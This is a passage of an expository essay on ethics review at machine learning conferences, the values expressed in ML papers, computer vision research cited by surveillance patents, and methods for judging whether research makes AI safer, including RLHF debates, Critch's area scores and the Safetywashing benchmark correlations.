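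Michael Bernstein and his colleagues at Stanford, who ran the review, then surveyed the researchers. All who answered were willing to go through it again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. The group was small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. The 58% can't be compared directly with the 17% at ICLR to judge how much better early review works, because grant holders were reporting on their own projects to the people who had reviewed them, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new dataset to a useful conversation. Early review did, however, let the panel ask for a different dataset before anyone had paid for the first one.

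For a 2023 paper, Kimberly Do, Rock Yuren Pang, Jiachen Jiang and Katharina Reinecke interviewed 20 researchers from various areas of computer science about the unintended consequences of their work. Most thought it important to consider these consequences but rarely did. They had no established way of doing it, and academic life rewarded them for publishing quickly. An early review gives researchers a time and a method for it. Do and her colleagues distinguish unintended consequences from unanticipated ones. The face recognition group does not intend to have innocent people arrested, but it can easily anticipate that some will be.

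Some conference organizers agree that they are the wrong people to review research ethics. In 2021 NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, accepted six papers after their authors dealt with ethical problems and rejected one. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* calls ethics review highly valuable but very difficult to do well once papers have been submitted, and recommends doing as much of it as possible before then. Security researchers, who often probe other people's systems, have gone further. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of security and privacy conferences, records research ethics committees, compulsory ethics sections and offers of advice to unsure authors.

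### What the remedies would cost

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag and state whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the disclosure without telling the other reviewers where the paper had been submitted or how it had scored. Currently, a rejected paper starts over when resubmitted. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for a paper's previous reviews, which might reveal who wrote it, and not to assume that a paper they have seen before is unchanged.

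This would remove most of the advantage of waiting for a new panel, and the extra work seems manageable. About three-quarters of flagged ICLR papers are rejected or withdrawn, so the 1,100 flags of 2026 would give other conferences roughly 800 papers to check if all the authors resubmitted. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (Chen, Mackey and Poland, 2023) reports that 396 people agreed to serve as ethics reviewers for NeurIPS in 2023. With that many reviewers, each would check about two of the resubmitted papers, on top of the newly flagged ones.

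Getting authors to disclose flags honestly is a bigger problem than the labor involved. NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree, so another conference could not easily detect an undisclosed flag. The conferences would have to share records, which is feasible because all three run their reviews on OpenReview. Mistaken flags would also carry over to later submissions, and a reviewer with a mild concern may not raise it if the flag could affect a student at all three conferences.

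Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences require an ethics check early in a project as a condition of submitting the paper later. This deals with the real difficulty, timing, but would take a lot of reviewing time. One hour of ethics review for each of the roughly 30,000 NeurIPS submissions of 2026 would take about 15 years of full-time work, and the conference would also have to check projects that never became papers. An hour is also short for a review. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that confidential panels examine the evidence when authors claim that a highly capable model is safe, which they estimate would take 40 to 60 hours per paper.

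The conferences have little time to spare. ICLR now limits each author to 20 papers because the growth in submissions has begun to strain its reviewing. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that ICML may reject all of an author's papers if one of them abuses the system, for instance with low-quality AI-generated text. A conference could restrict early checks to projects that collect data about people or have an obviously sensitive use. That would cover face recognition and exempt theoretical work, but it would miss general methods that turn out to matter more than any single application.

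Funders are in a better position than NeurIPS to review the ethics of research. They read far fewer proposals than NeurIPS reads papers, they already employ people to judge them, and they can withhold money before researchers collect any data. But they don't review research that companies fund themselves.

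## What machine learning papers aim at and where they lead

Ethics reviewers look for problems in a paper, but its authors spend most of it explaining its merits. Because they want to get published, they give reasons they expect other researchers to accept. Those reasons are good evidence of what machine learning researchers count as success, whatever the field's codes of ethics require.

### A hundred of the most cited papers

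Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and noted every quality presented as desirable. A claim that a method beats the state of the art, for example, counted towards performance. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, so as not to overlook them, and added other values as they found them. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

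Performance appeared in 96 of the papers, generalization (working well on new data or new tasks) in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The team also graded how each paper connected its project to a need of society:

| Connection to a need of society | Papers |
|---|---|
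| Mentions no such need | 68 |
| States a need but does not justify the connection | 17 |
| Justifies the connection somewhat | 11 |
| Justifies the connection rigorously | 4 |

One paper discussed possible harm and another mentioned it. The other 98 did neither, including papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesizing video.

Such grading depends on judgment, so pairs of annotators both worked through 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a sentence expressed a given value. But they were checking for 75 values, most of them absent from any one sentence, so they would often have agreed by luck. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which in its basic form is

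κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how far raters agree. It is 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 if they always agree. Variants of kappa were 0.45 for the values in each paper, 0.60 for the grades on social need, and 0.79 for the grades on possible harm. The finding that papers rarely discuss possible harm is therefore firmer than the exact figure for any one value.

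These results are what one would expect from a field that counts an accurate but harmful system as a success. Authors used words such as "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for accuracy. They nearly always measured accuracy as an average that weights every prediction equally, and none of them discussed whether equal weighting was appropriate.

Authors who didn't mention harm weren't necessarily indifferent to it. Nobody had asked them to discuss it, and when NeurIPS asked for impact statements in 2020, four out of five contained at least one synonym of "negative". Authors may also leave out a benefit that every reader already knows. The most cited papers are not typical, though they are the ones students imitate.

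Birhane and colleagues also claim that the field's values concentrate power among those who already have it. The share of papers with corporate authors or funding rose from 45% in 2008 and 2009 to 79% ten years later. Only 15% of the papers that praised efficiency valued needing few resources, and many presented efficiency as a way to work on a larger scale. Company money clearly matters more than it did, but a faster algorithm also helps a student with one old computer, so drawing a conclusion about power from an author's praise of speed requires some interpretation.

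### Ten values in 226,600 abstracts

A much larger study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), used software to look for values in the abstracts of 226,600 papers. The papers appeared between 2013 and 2022 in 86 conferences and journals across 32 areas of computing. The researchers settled on ten common values. Eight concern the quality of the research or its usefulness to others in the field, such as novelty, simplicity and openness. The other two are integrity, which covers fairness, privacy and ethics, and implications for society.

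The team took one sentence from each of 12 abstracts per venue, 1,032 in all, and two researchers labeled them by hand. It then built a list of telltale words for each value and tested the lists on sentences it had set aside. The usual measure for such a test is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged sentences that really express the value, and R is the share of sentences expressing the value that the program flags. The scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. If P and R are both 0.71, the program misses 29% of the sentences it should find, and 29% of those it flags are mistakes. Asking a language model to do the labeling gave worse results for at least five of the ten values.

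Abstracts are also a poor place to look for social motives. Birhane and colleagues found that authors who mention the real world usually do so in the introduction and don't return to it. They also tried automatic labeling and found that it favors values that are easy to spot. Jiang and colleagues report that authors more often imply a value than name it, for instance by writing "propose a technique" when they mean that the technique is new. The word lists are therefore better for comparing fields than for measuring how much researchers care about society.

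Between 2013 and 2022, seven of the ten values became more common in abstracts from AI subfields. Only two of the ten directly concern ethics or society, so at least five of the seven do not, and a turn towards the public good cannot explain most of the change. AI researchers seem to have become better at advertising their work in general.

Computer vision abstracts emphasize performance, generalization and novelty. Researchers who combine computing with another subject, as in computational biology or the study of how people use computers, write more about openness and less about novelty and efficiency. Many of these researchers use the same techniques as machine learning researchers, so techniques alone do not determine what a field rewards.

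### From computer vision papers to surveillance patents

Authors' stated aims don't show how other people use their results. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied those uses for computer vision, the study of programs that interpret images, in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (*Nature*, June 2025). They collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), a leading conference in the field, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

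In *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, a 404 Media article on an earlier version of the study, Kalluri said the team read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 citing patents by hand. The team searched the rest for words it associated with surveillance. In the sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data relating to humans, according to the publisher's press release, reprinted in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

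Birhane concluded that the field shows "pervasive and normalised surveillance", contrary to the belief that only a little of this research is harmful, as quoted in LatestLY's *5-Fold Surge in Research Linked to Surveillance-Enabling Patents, Study Finds*. But the category of human data is very broad, including faces and limbs, people out shopping, and the insides of homes and offices. A car that detects a pedestrian so it can brake also extracts human data. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) states the result more carefully, saying that most of the patents "can be used in surveillance technologies".

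The fivefold rise also needs to be compared with the growth of the field. Suppose a conference published 1,000 papers in one decade and 5,000 in another, and a tenth of the papers in each decade led to surveillance patents. The number of such papers would rise from 100 to 500, but their share would stay the same. CVPR grew a great deal over this period, so the fivefold figure shows that the field supplies more material for surveillance, but not that a larger share of its papers leads to it.

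Kalluri and colleagues also object that authors often call people "objects", and they think this hides what the research is for. Computer vision researchers use the word for anything a program can pick out of a picture, including cups and trees, so most of them probably aren't hiding anything. The habit may still make it easier to write a paper on tracking people without thinking about them.

### What a patent citation can show

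Inventors have to show that an invention is new, so patents cite earlier work that resembles it. Sometimes a patent examiner adds the citation, and the inventor may never have read the paper. Somebody considered each cited paper relevant to the invention, but the inventor may not have needed it.

The patent doesn't show that anyone was harmed, either. Companies patent many things they never build. Their lawyers also often list every conceivable use to make a patent broader, so a word search will pick up some inventions that nobody meant for surveillance. On the other hand, a police supplier can copy a published method without patenting anything. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that has counted surveillance papers directly, notes that the published literature leaves out classified research and unpublished work in industry. Public patents leave out secret projects too, so Kalluri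 and colleagues could have overestimated or underestimated the connection between research and surveillance.

Thousands of citations together, though, are useful evidence of what researchers can foresee. The face recognition group can know that companies regularly patent ways of watching people that draw on papers like its own, even if it cannot know which company will use its method. On Heather Douglas's account of negligence, scientists are responsible for what a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen. This study makes it harder for computer vision researchers to say that surveillance never occurred to them. It also weakens the answer "foundational" on a conference checklist, at least for papers about detecting people.

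It is less clear what the group should do about it. If it had never written the paper, another group might have published the same method a few months later. The patents also give little evidence of how much good the field does. To find out whether computer vision leaves people better off, someone would have to trace its uses in medicine, farming and road safety with the same care, and estimate how much each use helped or hurt. Kalluri and colleagues have shown that much of the research can lead to surveillance, which is enough to justify a duty to think about that risk but not to judge whether the research programme as a whole is good or bad.

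### What researchers say they want

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in January 2024, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 70% thought that AI safety research should have higher priority. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. They worried about human extinction, false information, manipulation of public opinion, authoritarian control and economic inequality.

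Writing in Communications of the ACM about the survey, Moshe Vardi looked for the word "risk" in the 2024 NeurIPS call for papers. He found it once, in a warning that papers breaking the rules "risk being removed without consideration". He acknowledged that the conference has a code of ethics, but thought the dangers of AI had not yet become a major topic there.

Only about 15% of the researchers invited to the survey took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. The survey also predates much of the recent progress in AI. In a smaller survey that AAAI published in March 2025, 77% of 475 respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). But about 70% opposed halting research on such intelligence until people could fully control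 it.

Researchers could give these answers and still see safety as a limit on research, or as somebody else's specialty. A researcher who wants more money for safety research may still want his or her own papers to be judged on accuracy. Neither survey asked whether reviewers should mark down a sound paper because it is likely to do harm, which would most directly test support for safety as a goal of the field.

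NeurIPS and ICML have separate tracks for position papers, which can propose what the field should value. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) used a language model to classify 191 of these papers. The model classified 143 (75%) as proposing adjustments to an existing practice, such as a flawed benchmark, and 33 as proposing a new direction. A person who classified the papers without seeing the model's answers agreed with it 81% of the time. Only one of the 191 papers stated what observation would count against its position.

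Reviewers gave almost the same average rating to papers proposing new directions (6.29 on a common ten-point scale) and papers proposing adjustments (6.24). One would expect the adjustments to be rated higher if, as Yang and colleagues suggest, reviewers can check whether a benchmark is flawed but have to guess at the long-run future of research to judge whether the field should change its priorities. Authors may be more cautious than reviewers require, although the data don't include withdrawn papers.

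### Welfare as a measure of success

Several recent proposals would have reviewers ask whether research benefits people. The most mathematical is *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026). Rosenfeld and Xu, who first made their case in 2025, want researchers to treat the well-being of the people affected as a core concern, alongside familiar ones such as whether a model works on new data.

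In their main example, a school can give extra help to a limited number of students before an exam they must pass to graduate. It trains a model to predict whom the help would benefit. Even an accurate model leaves out how much each student would gain from passing, and whether the students it selects will turn up. If places are scarce, students will also compete to look suitable. Rosenfeld and Xu borrow a formula from welfare economics that makes some of these matters explicit:

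welfare = average of w(x) · u(x).

Here u(x) is how much person x gains from the decisions, and w(x) is the weight society gives to that gain. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which everybody has a weight of 1, and a person gains 1 from a correct prediction and 0 from a wrong one. So people who maximize accuracy have already chosen whose gains matter, usually without noticing.

Suppose a correct prediction is worth 1 for each of 80 students and 10 for each of another 20 who are close to dropping out. Model A is right about all of the 80 and half of the 20, so its accuracy is 90% and its total gain is 80 + 100 = 180. Model B is right about 65 of the 80 and all of the 20, so its accuracy is 85% and its total gain is 65 + 200 = 265. Model A would rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard, although Model B does more for the students.

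A reviewer who followed Rosenfeld and Xu would ask four questions about any paper with a social use: what is scarce, who competes for it, what those people can do to get more of it, and whose gains the method counts. The paper would not need complete answers. Rosenfeld and Xu compare this to generalization, which reviewers expect an experimental paper to address even if it has no theorem about it. They also imagine benchmarks on which teams compete to produce the most social value. This may be the most practical part of the proposal, because it would use the competition for high scores that already drives the field.

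The formula is less helpful when people disagree about the weights. Suppose a police search with the face recognition model finds a missing child, a gain of 100, but also returns 200 innocent people who lose 0.4 each. With equal weights the result is 100 − 80 = 20, so the search is worthwhile. If society gives the innocent people twice the weight, the result is 100 − 160 = −60. Rosenfeld and Xu leave the weights to a "social planner", a real or imaginary body that represents society's preferences, and warn designers against imposing their own. A reviewer can therefore insist that authors state their weights and count people in the crowd as well as the police, but cannot prove the weights right or wrong.

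### Evidence for claims about society

Other proposals start from what authors already claim. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that machine learning researchers gain money and influence by promising social benefits but rarely have to show that the benefits are real. One of their examples is a 2014 paper that described its face recognition method as "closely approaching human-level performance". Detroit police later arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, because of a face recognition error.

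The error illustrates how little a benchmark score shows about arrests, though it doesn't refute the paper, since the police used a different system under different conditions. Kou and colleagues want researchers to defend claims about society as they would any other claim in a paper, with reasoning and credible evidence. They suggest collecting the kinds of social claims found in papers, working out what evidence each kind needs, and drawing diagrams that connect every claim to its support.

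Under this rule, a reviewer would mark sentences in the face recognition paper such as "our method will make cities safer". The authors would then have to support each claimed benefit with evidence from actual use, narrow the claim or delete it. This differs from the 2018 proposal by Hecht and colleagues, who wanted authors to add the harms they had left out. Reviewers already ask for evidence that a method is faster, so the rule would only modestly extend what they do.

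Kou and colleagues think deleting claims is not enough, because readers and funders will still infer a benefit in a field whose researchers pride themselves on being useful. They may be right about readers, but a reviewer cannot fairly demand evidence for a promise the authors never made. The rule therefore makes little difference to a paper that states only its error rate.

In *We Need Responsible, Application-Driven AI Research* (ICML 2025), Sarah Hartman, Cheng Soon Ong, Julia Powles and Petra Kuhnert argue that researchers should work with people who know the setting in which a system will operate, choose methods and measures that suit it, and test the system in stages. Under this approach, a reviewer would ask who helped to define the problem and why the chosen measure matters to them, and would want to see a trial outside the laboratory. If the face recognition group had consulted only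 the police, the reviewer could ask why nobody had talked to the people being filmed. The approach fits a project with a known use, but a theorist could not follow it without inventing an application.

### Stricter tests for projects that promise to help

Some researchers already make social benefit their main aim. They work with hospitals, charities or governments, and conferences such as AAAI have special tracks for their papers. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, complain that reviewers in these tracks favour projects that both invent a new method and put it to use. A charity may need only a standard method and good advice. If its academic partners need a new method in order to publish, they have a reason to steer the project towards a problem the charity doesn't have.

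Wilder and Zhou would let reviewers give credit for either contribution alone. A paper could report how an organization used an ordinary model and whether better predictions improved anyone's life. Reviewers would also welcome comparisons with very simple methods, such as predicting from a single variable, because a small organization can maintain such methods after the researchers leave. Authors may now fear that a strong result for a simple method will make their own seem unnecessary.

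They would be much stricter about claims that a system has helped. Authors who run a randomized trial should publish their plan beforehand, including which outcomes they will measure, so that they can't search the data afterwards for something that improved. They should check that the trial is large enough to detect a realistic effect and explain why their outcome matters. For example, a health messaging project may measure how many people open the messages because that is easier than measuring whether anyone became healthier. Doctors made a similar mistake when they judged the heart drug flecainide by its effect on irregular heartbeats rather than on survival.

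When researchers can't run a trial, they often compare results before and after introducing a system, which can be badly misleading. Suppose attendance at a clinic is 60%, 62%, 64% and 66% in the four months before a new scheduling system, and 67%, 68%, 69% and 70% in the four months after. The average rose from 63% to 68.5%. But if the earlier trend had continued, attendance would have been 68%, 70%, 72% and 74%, an average of 71%, so the system may have lowered attendance by 2.5 points. Wilder and Zhou want authors to at least report such trends.

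A reviewer applying these standards would reject some papers that now look like successes and accept others that report dull but useful results. Of all the proposals, this one is closest to how medicine judges a treatment. However, it covers only researchers who have promised to help somebody, who are a small part of the field. The face recognition group could avoid it by submitting to the main track.

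### Benefits that nobody foresaw

The main objection to rewarding research for its benefits is that nobody can recognize them in advance. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that no one had found a military use for number theory, and any reviewer who scored his papers on usefulness then would have given them no marks. Since the late 1970s, number theory has been the basis for much of the encryption that protects bank payments and military messages.

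Famous cases prove only that undirected research sometimes produces useful results, because people forget the projects that led nowhere. Two American studies of the 1960s tried to be more systematic. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight traced about 700 advances behind 20 weapons systems and attributed two of them, or 0.3%, to undirected science. The National Science Foundation's TRACES study followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the videotape recorder, and classed about 70% of the key events as research with no practical mission. Each result supported the sponsoring agency's case for its own budget. But TRACES also went much further back, and basic research often takes decades to become useful, so the two results are less contradictory than they seem.

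The objection is strongest if most of the benefit comes from a few successes. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 undirected projects produce a benefit of 100 each and the rest produce nothing, for a total of 1,000. Out of 1,000 directed projects, 300 produce a benefit of 2 each, for a total of 600. Undirected research does more good overall, but a reviewer who always picks the project more likely to help will choose a directed one, because it has a 30% chance of helping and an undirected one has a 1% chance. If each undirected success produced a benefit of only 50, the undirected total would fall to 500 and directed research would do more good. Nobody knows the real figures for machine learning.

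This is a good reason not to grade every paper on its predicted benefit, but most of the proposals require less than that. Wilder and Zhou want people to measure a benefit after it has supposedly happened, which takes no foresight. Kou and colleagues want evidence for predictions that authors have chosen to make. Number theory would satisfy both rules if its authors claimed no benefits. The approach of Hartman and her colleagues would do more damage if a conference applied it to everyone, since Hardy had no users to consult. Rosenfeld and Xu limit their principle to social uses of machine learning, where researchers can usually tell who is affected. They still face the other half of the objection, that people disagree about what counts as a benefit, and they acknowledge that welfare economics can be criticized for being subjective and for having to compare one person's gain with another's.

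Rosenfeld and Xu also concede that the critics may be right about accuracy. Language models gained many unexpected abilities because researchers got better at the narrow task of predicting the next word, and a reviewer who demanded a social purpose might have discouraged that work. Rosenfeld and Xu reply that better predictions will not create more school places or jobs, so somebody will still have to decide who gets them, though they add that they "may be proven wrong".

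Outside demands can improve a field's methods, though defenders of free inquiry sometimes assume that they always make research worse. Kou and colleagues cite the AIDS activists of the 1980s, who objected that drug trials used patients too similar to one another to show how treatments would work in ordinary practice. The activists' pressure helped scientists develop a second, more practical kind of trial alongside the traditional one. The example is weaker evidence that outsiders can improve a field's goals, because the activists and the doctors already agreed that they wanted to treat AIDS.

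The argument from unforeseen benefit also supports present practice less than it appears to, because company budgets, military grants and shared benchmarks already direct much machine learning research. Unlike Hardy, a student who spends a year lowering an error rate from 3% to 2% is not following curiosity wherever it leads. John McCarthy, who had defended free inquiry against Weizenbaum, made a similar complaint about computer chess in 1997. He compared it to geneticists breeding fruit flies to race each other, which would produce some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies" (quoted in Kou and colleagues).

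## How to judge whether a line of research makes AI safer

A conference that wanted to reward research for making AI safer would first have to recognize such research, and the benefit to safety often comes with other effects. For example, the face recognition group's better model returns 200 innocent people in each police search instead of 300. But if the police search twice as often because the model is better, they will pick out 400 innocent people for every 300 they picked out before.

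Work that makes an AI system more reliable often also increases its capabilities (what it can do), or at least makes it easier to sell, and people then trust it with more.

*AI Safety* (2024) takes this worry to an extreme by comparing AI to a rock climber who is bound to fall. Helping him hold on for longer only lets him climb higher and fall further. Likewise, if AI systems are bound to fail at some point, and more powerful ones do more damage when they fail, then measures that postpone the failure could make it worse. This conclusion depends heavily on failure being certain and on nothing limiting the damage. A climber who has a rope, or a fair chance of reaching the top, is better off with a good grip. Even people who reject the argument need some way to distinguish research that would limit the damage of a failure from research that would only postpone it.

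### Training from human feedback

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback contributed to safety. In this method, developers train a language model to give answers that people prefer. It is part of alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to do what their developers or users want.

The usual example is GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next word. The AI researcher David Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that a user who wanted a translation had to get it indirectly, for instance by typing a list of English fruits with their French names and leaving the last French name blank. The model could already translate, and alignment techniques trained it to do so on request. Supporters of this research see it as a direct route to safety because a very competent system is less likely to do something that nobody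 wants if developers have more control over what it tries to do.

Critics point out that the same techniques turned GPT-3 into what Krueger calls "a product you could use without any cleverness". In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) add that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on people's preferences about summaries and code can amount to making it more intelligent.

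Both sides accept that the training made models more useful and better at following instructions. They disagree about what would have happened without it. If companies would have released equally powerful models anyway, the training made those models safer. But if companies would have held back models that didn't reliably follow instructions, the training led millions of people to rely on powerful models sooner. GPT-3 suggests that the critics are at least partly right, since few people would have used a chatbot that needed contrived prompts to answer questions.

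### Critch's scores

In 2020 Andrew Critch, who worked at Russell's center in Berkeley, scored ten areas of AI research for people who want to prevent human extinction or anything comparably bad. He gave each area marks out of ten for how much new work in it would help, how much a researcher would learn about the problem by doing that work, and how neglected the area was. Three of his rows were:

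| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar data | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave robustness research, in the first row, only 1 out of 10, which is surprising because robustness sounds like safety. A robust face recognition model trained on daylight photographs, for example, still works at night. Critch's main reason was that companies cannot sell products that break in new surroundings, so they will pay for this research whatever anyone else does. He expected progress to help them release more AI sooner, which would leave governments less time to agree on treaties about it. His objection to learning human preferences was similar. He also thought that robustness researchers seldom reflect on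 society and therefore overlook the consequences of what they build.

He valued robustness research more for its educational value. Suppose people run an AI operation a million times, and each run has the same small chance of causing a catastrophe. To be even 55% sure of avoiding one, each run must be 99.99994% likely to be safe, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. A thousand successful laboratory runs cannot establish that level of safety, particularly if the world changes afterwards.

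Accountability scored well because of Critch's theory of how technical work helps. Legislators seldom demand what engineers call impossible. Companies can dismiss a demand as unrealistic if the methods for meeting it are ten years away, but less easily once a working method exists. Critch therefore wanted researchers to anticipate what the public would demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years and show that those demands could be met.

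One of several readers who replied to Critch online questioned the assumption that companies release a system as soon as it is reliable enough. Suppose a system scores 40 for reliability and 40 for speed, and both scores rise by 5 a year. If the company is waiting only for a reliability of 50, it will release the system in two years. A discovery that adds 10 points of reliability lets it release the system immediately, with the same reliability of 50. But if the company is waiting for the two scores to add up to 100, the discovery brings the release forward by only one year, and the system's reliability on release is 55 instead of 50. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in practice that one can roughly treat it as the only factor.

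He may be right about ordinary faults, but companies have much less reason to prepare for rare disasters. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues that existing incentives make systems only partly robust, and seldom robust to extreme events outside anyone's experience. It cites Boeing, which cut corners on the 737 MAX to keep up with a competitor. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. If this argument is right, research on everyday robustness may deserve Critch's score of 1, while research on extreme events deserves more.

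Another reader, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, doubted that accountability had to wait for research. Medical regulators already inspect extensive documentation before they let a company sell a device that contains AI, and governments could require the same documentation from other AI companies without any new technique.

Critch called his scores "entirely subjective", and the replies show how much they depend on forecasts about companies and governments. A single score can also hide a mix of benefit and harm. He gave the mathematical study of agents a 3 because he thought some of it could be extremely useful and some could do harm, but a reader who saw only the number would probably conclude that the work hardly mattered.

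### Twenty-nine research directions and their side effects

Earlier that year, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) surveyed 29 research directions without scoring them. For each direction, Critch and Krueger described how it might help prevent human extinction and how it might backfire. They included directions with possible harmful effects because excluding them would have left "a very empty document".

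Even research on transparency, which lets engineers inspect how a system reaches its decisions, could also increase risk. With better inspection tools, engineers could build much more complex systems than they otherwise would. If the tools then stopped working on the most powerful systems, people would be in a more precarious position than before.

Critch and Krueger also separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Learning how to make one AI system serve one person helps researchers study the harder case of many systems serving many people. But if companies quickly sell a million such systems, the harder case will arise before anyone has studied it, and the systems may interfere with one another in ways their designers never considered.

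Critch and Krueger call their method rudimentary. It makes authors look for harm in work they believe in, which the NeurIPS impact statements often failed to do. But the method provides no way to compare the size of a benefit with that of a side effect.

### Safety relative to capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to measure effects on both safety and capabilities. They say safety research should improve the balance between the two, making AI safer than it would have become by default. They call an unintended gain in capabilities a "capabilities externality" and advise cautious researchers to avoid it altogether. They think capabilities can help or harm safety, since a more intelligent system may avoid accidents but may also do more damage in the wrong hands.

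To apply the rule, the authors of a paper measure how much their method improves a safety score, and then how much it changes performance on ordinary tasks. Suppose the face recognition group adds a detector that warns the operator when a photograph is unlike anything the model has seen. It compares two new versions with the old one:

| Version | Pairs judged correctly | Strange photographs detected |
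|---|---|---|
| Old model | 97% | 80% |
| Version B | 97% | 90% |
| Version C | 98% | 90% |

Version B has clearly improved the balance. Version C is just as good at detection, but the group has to check how well other models with 98% accuracy detect strange photographs. If they also catch about 90%, the gain in accuracy explains the whole improvement, and the group has contributed nothing to safety beyond what ordinary progress would have brought. Hendrycks and Mazeika report that more accurate real image models tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar images, but that some methods improve detection with little effect on accuracy.

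Hendrycks and Mazeika also supply a 15-item questionnaire for authors. One item asks authors to name a way in which their work could speed up the development of AI capabilities. Another asks whether the work helps with general goals such as efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness. The list of goals is so long that the answer would have to be yes for most machine learning papers, though Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive.

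Some researchers say they need more capable systems to study the dangers those systems pose. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety problems can be studied without them, and that the rest of the field is improving capabilities anyway. They also argue that teams that want to build powerful AI first because they trust their own motives can't count on keeping a large lead.

The rule doesn't produce agreement about which areas matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave their highest importance score to detecting unfamiliar inputs and to robustness against attackers, both closely related to the area Critch scored 1. They asked whether a method improves safety more than capabilities, while he asked who would use the method and how soon.

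Their measurements can miss the effect that concerned Krueger. According to him, GPT-3 could already do the tasks before alignment techniques made it convenient. A test that used clever prompts before and after the training might have found only a small gain in capabilities, even though the training helped create a product that changed how the public used AI. Researchers who apply the rule therefore also need to ask what people will deploy because of their method.

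### One capability score and many safety benchmarks

Hendrycks later helped test whether the field's safety benchmarks measured safety, in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The title refers to presenting gains in capabilities as gains in safety. If a larger model automatically scores higher on a "safety" benchmark, a company can train a larger model and announce that it has made AI safer.

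They started with 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more merely because its scores were more spread out. Then they combined the columns into one capability score,

capability of model i = w₁·B(i,1) + w₂·B(i,2) + … + w₁₂·B(i,12),

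where B(i,j) is model i's rescaled result on benchmark j. A standard technique called principal component analysis chooses the weights w so that the combined score spreads the models out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This works well if models that are good at one test tend to be good at the others, and they were. Among 26 chat models, the single score captured about 71% of the variation in all 12 benchmarks.

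The last step was to correlate the capability score with each safety benchmark. For capability scores x and safety scores y with means x̄ and ȳ, the ordinary correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

The correlation r is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line. For example, five models with capability scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 might score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on one safety benchmark. The top of the fraction is then 100 and the bottom is √(10 · 1,000) = 100, so r is 1.0. If they score 30, 28, 31, 29 and 30 on another benchmark, the top is 1 and the bottom is √(10 · 5.2), or about 7.2, so r is about 0.14.

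Building a more capable model would be enough to raise the score on the benchmark with a correlation of 1.0, but it would hardly help on the other. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, a version that replaces the scores with their ranks so that a few extreme models cannot dominate. It gives 1.0 for the first benchmark and about 0.10 for the second.

### What the correlations were in 2024

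These are some of the results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
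| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
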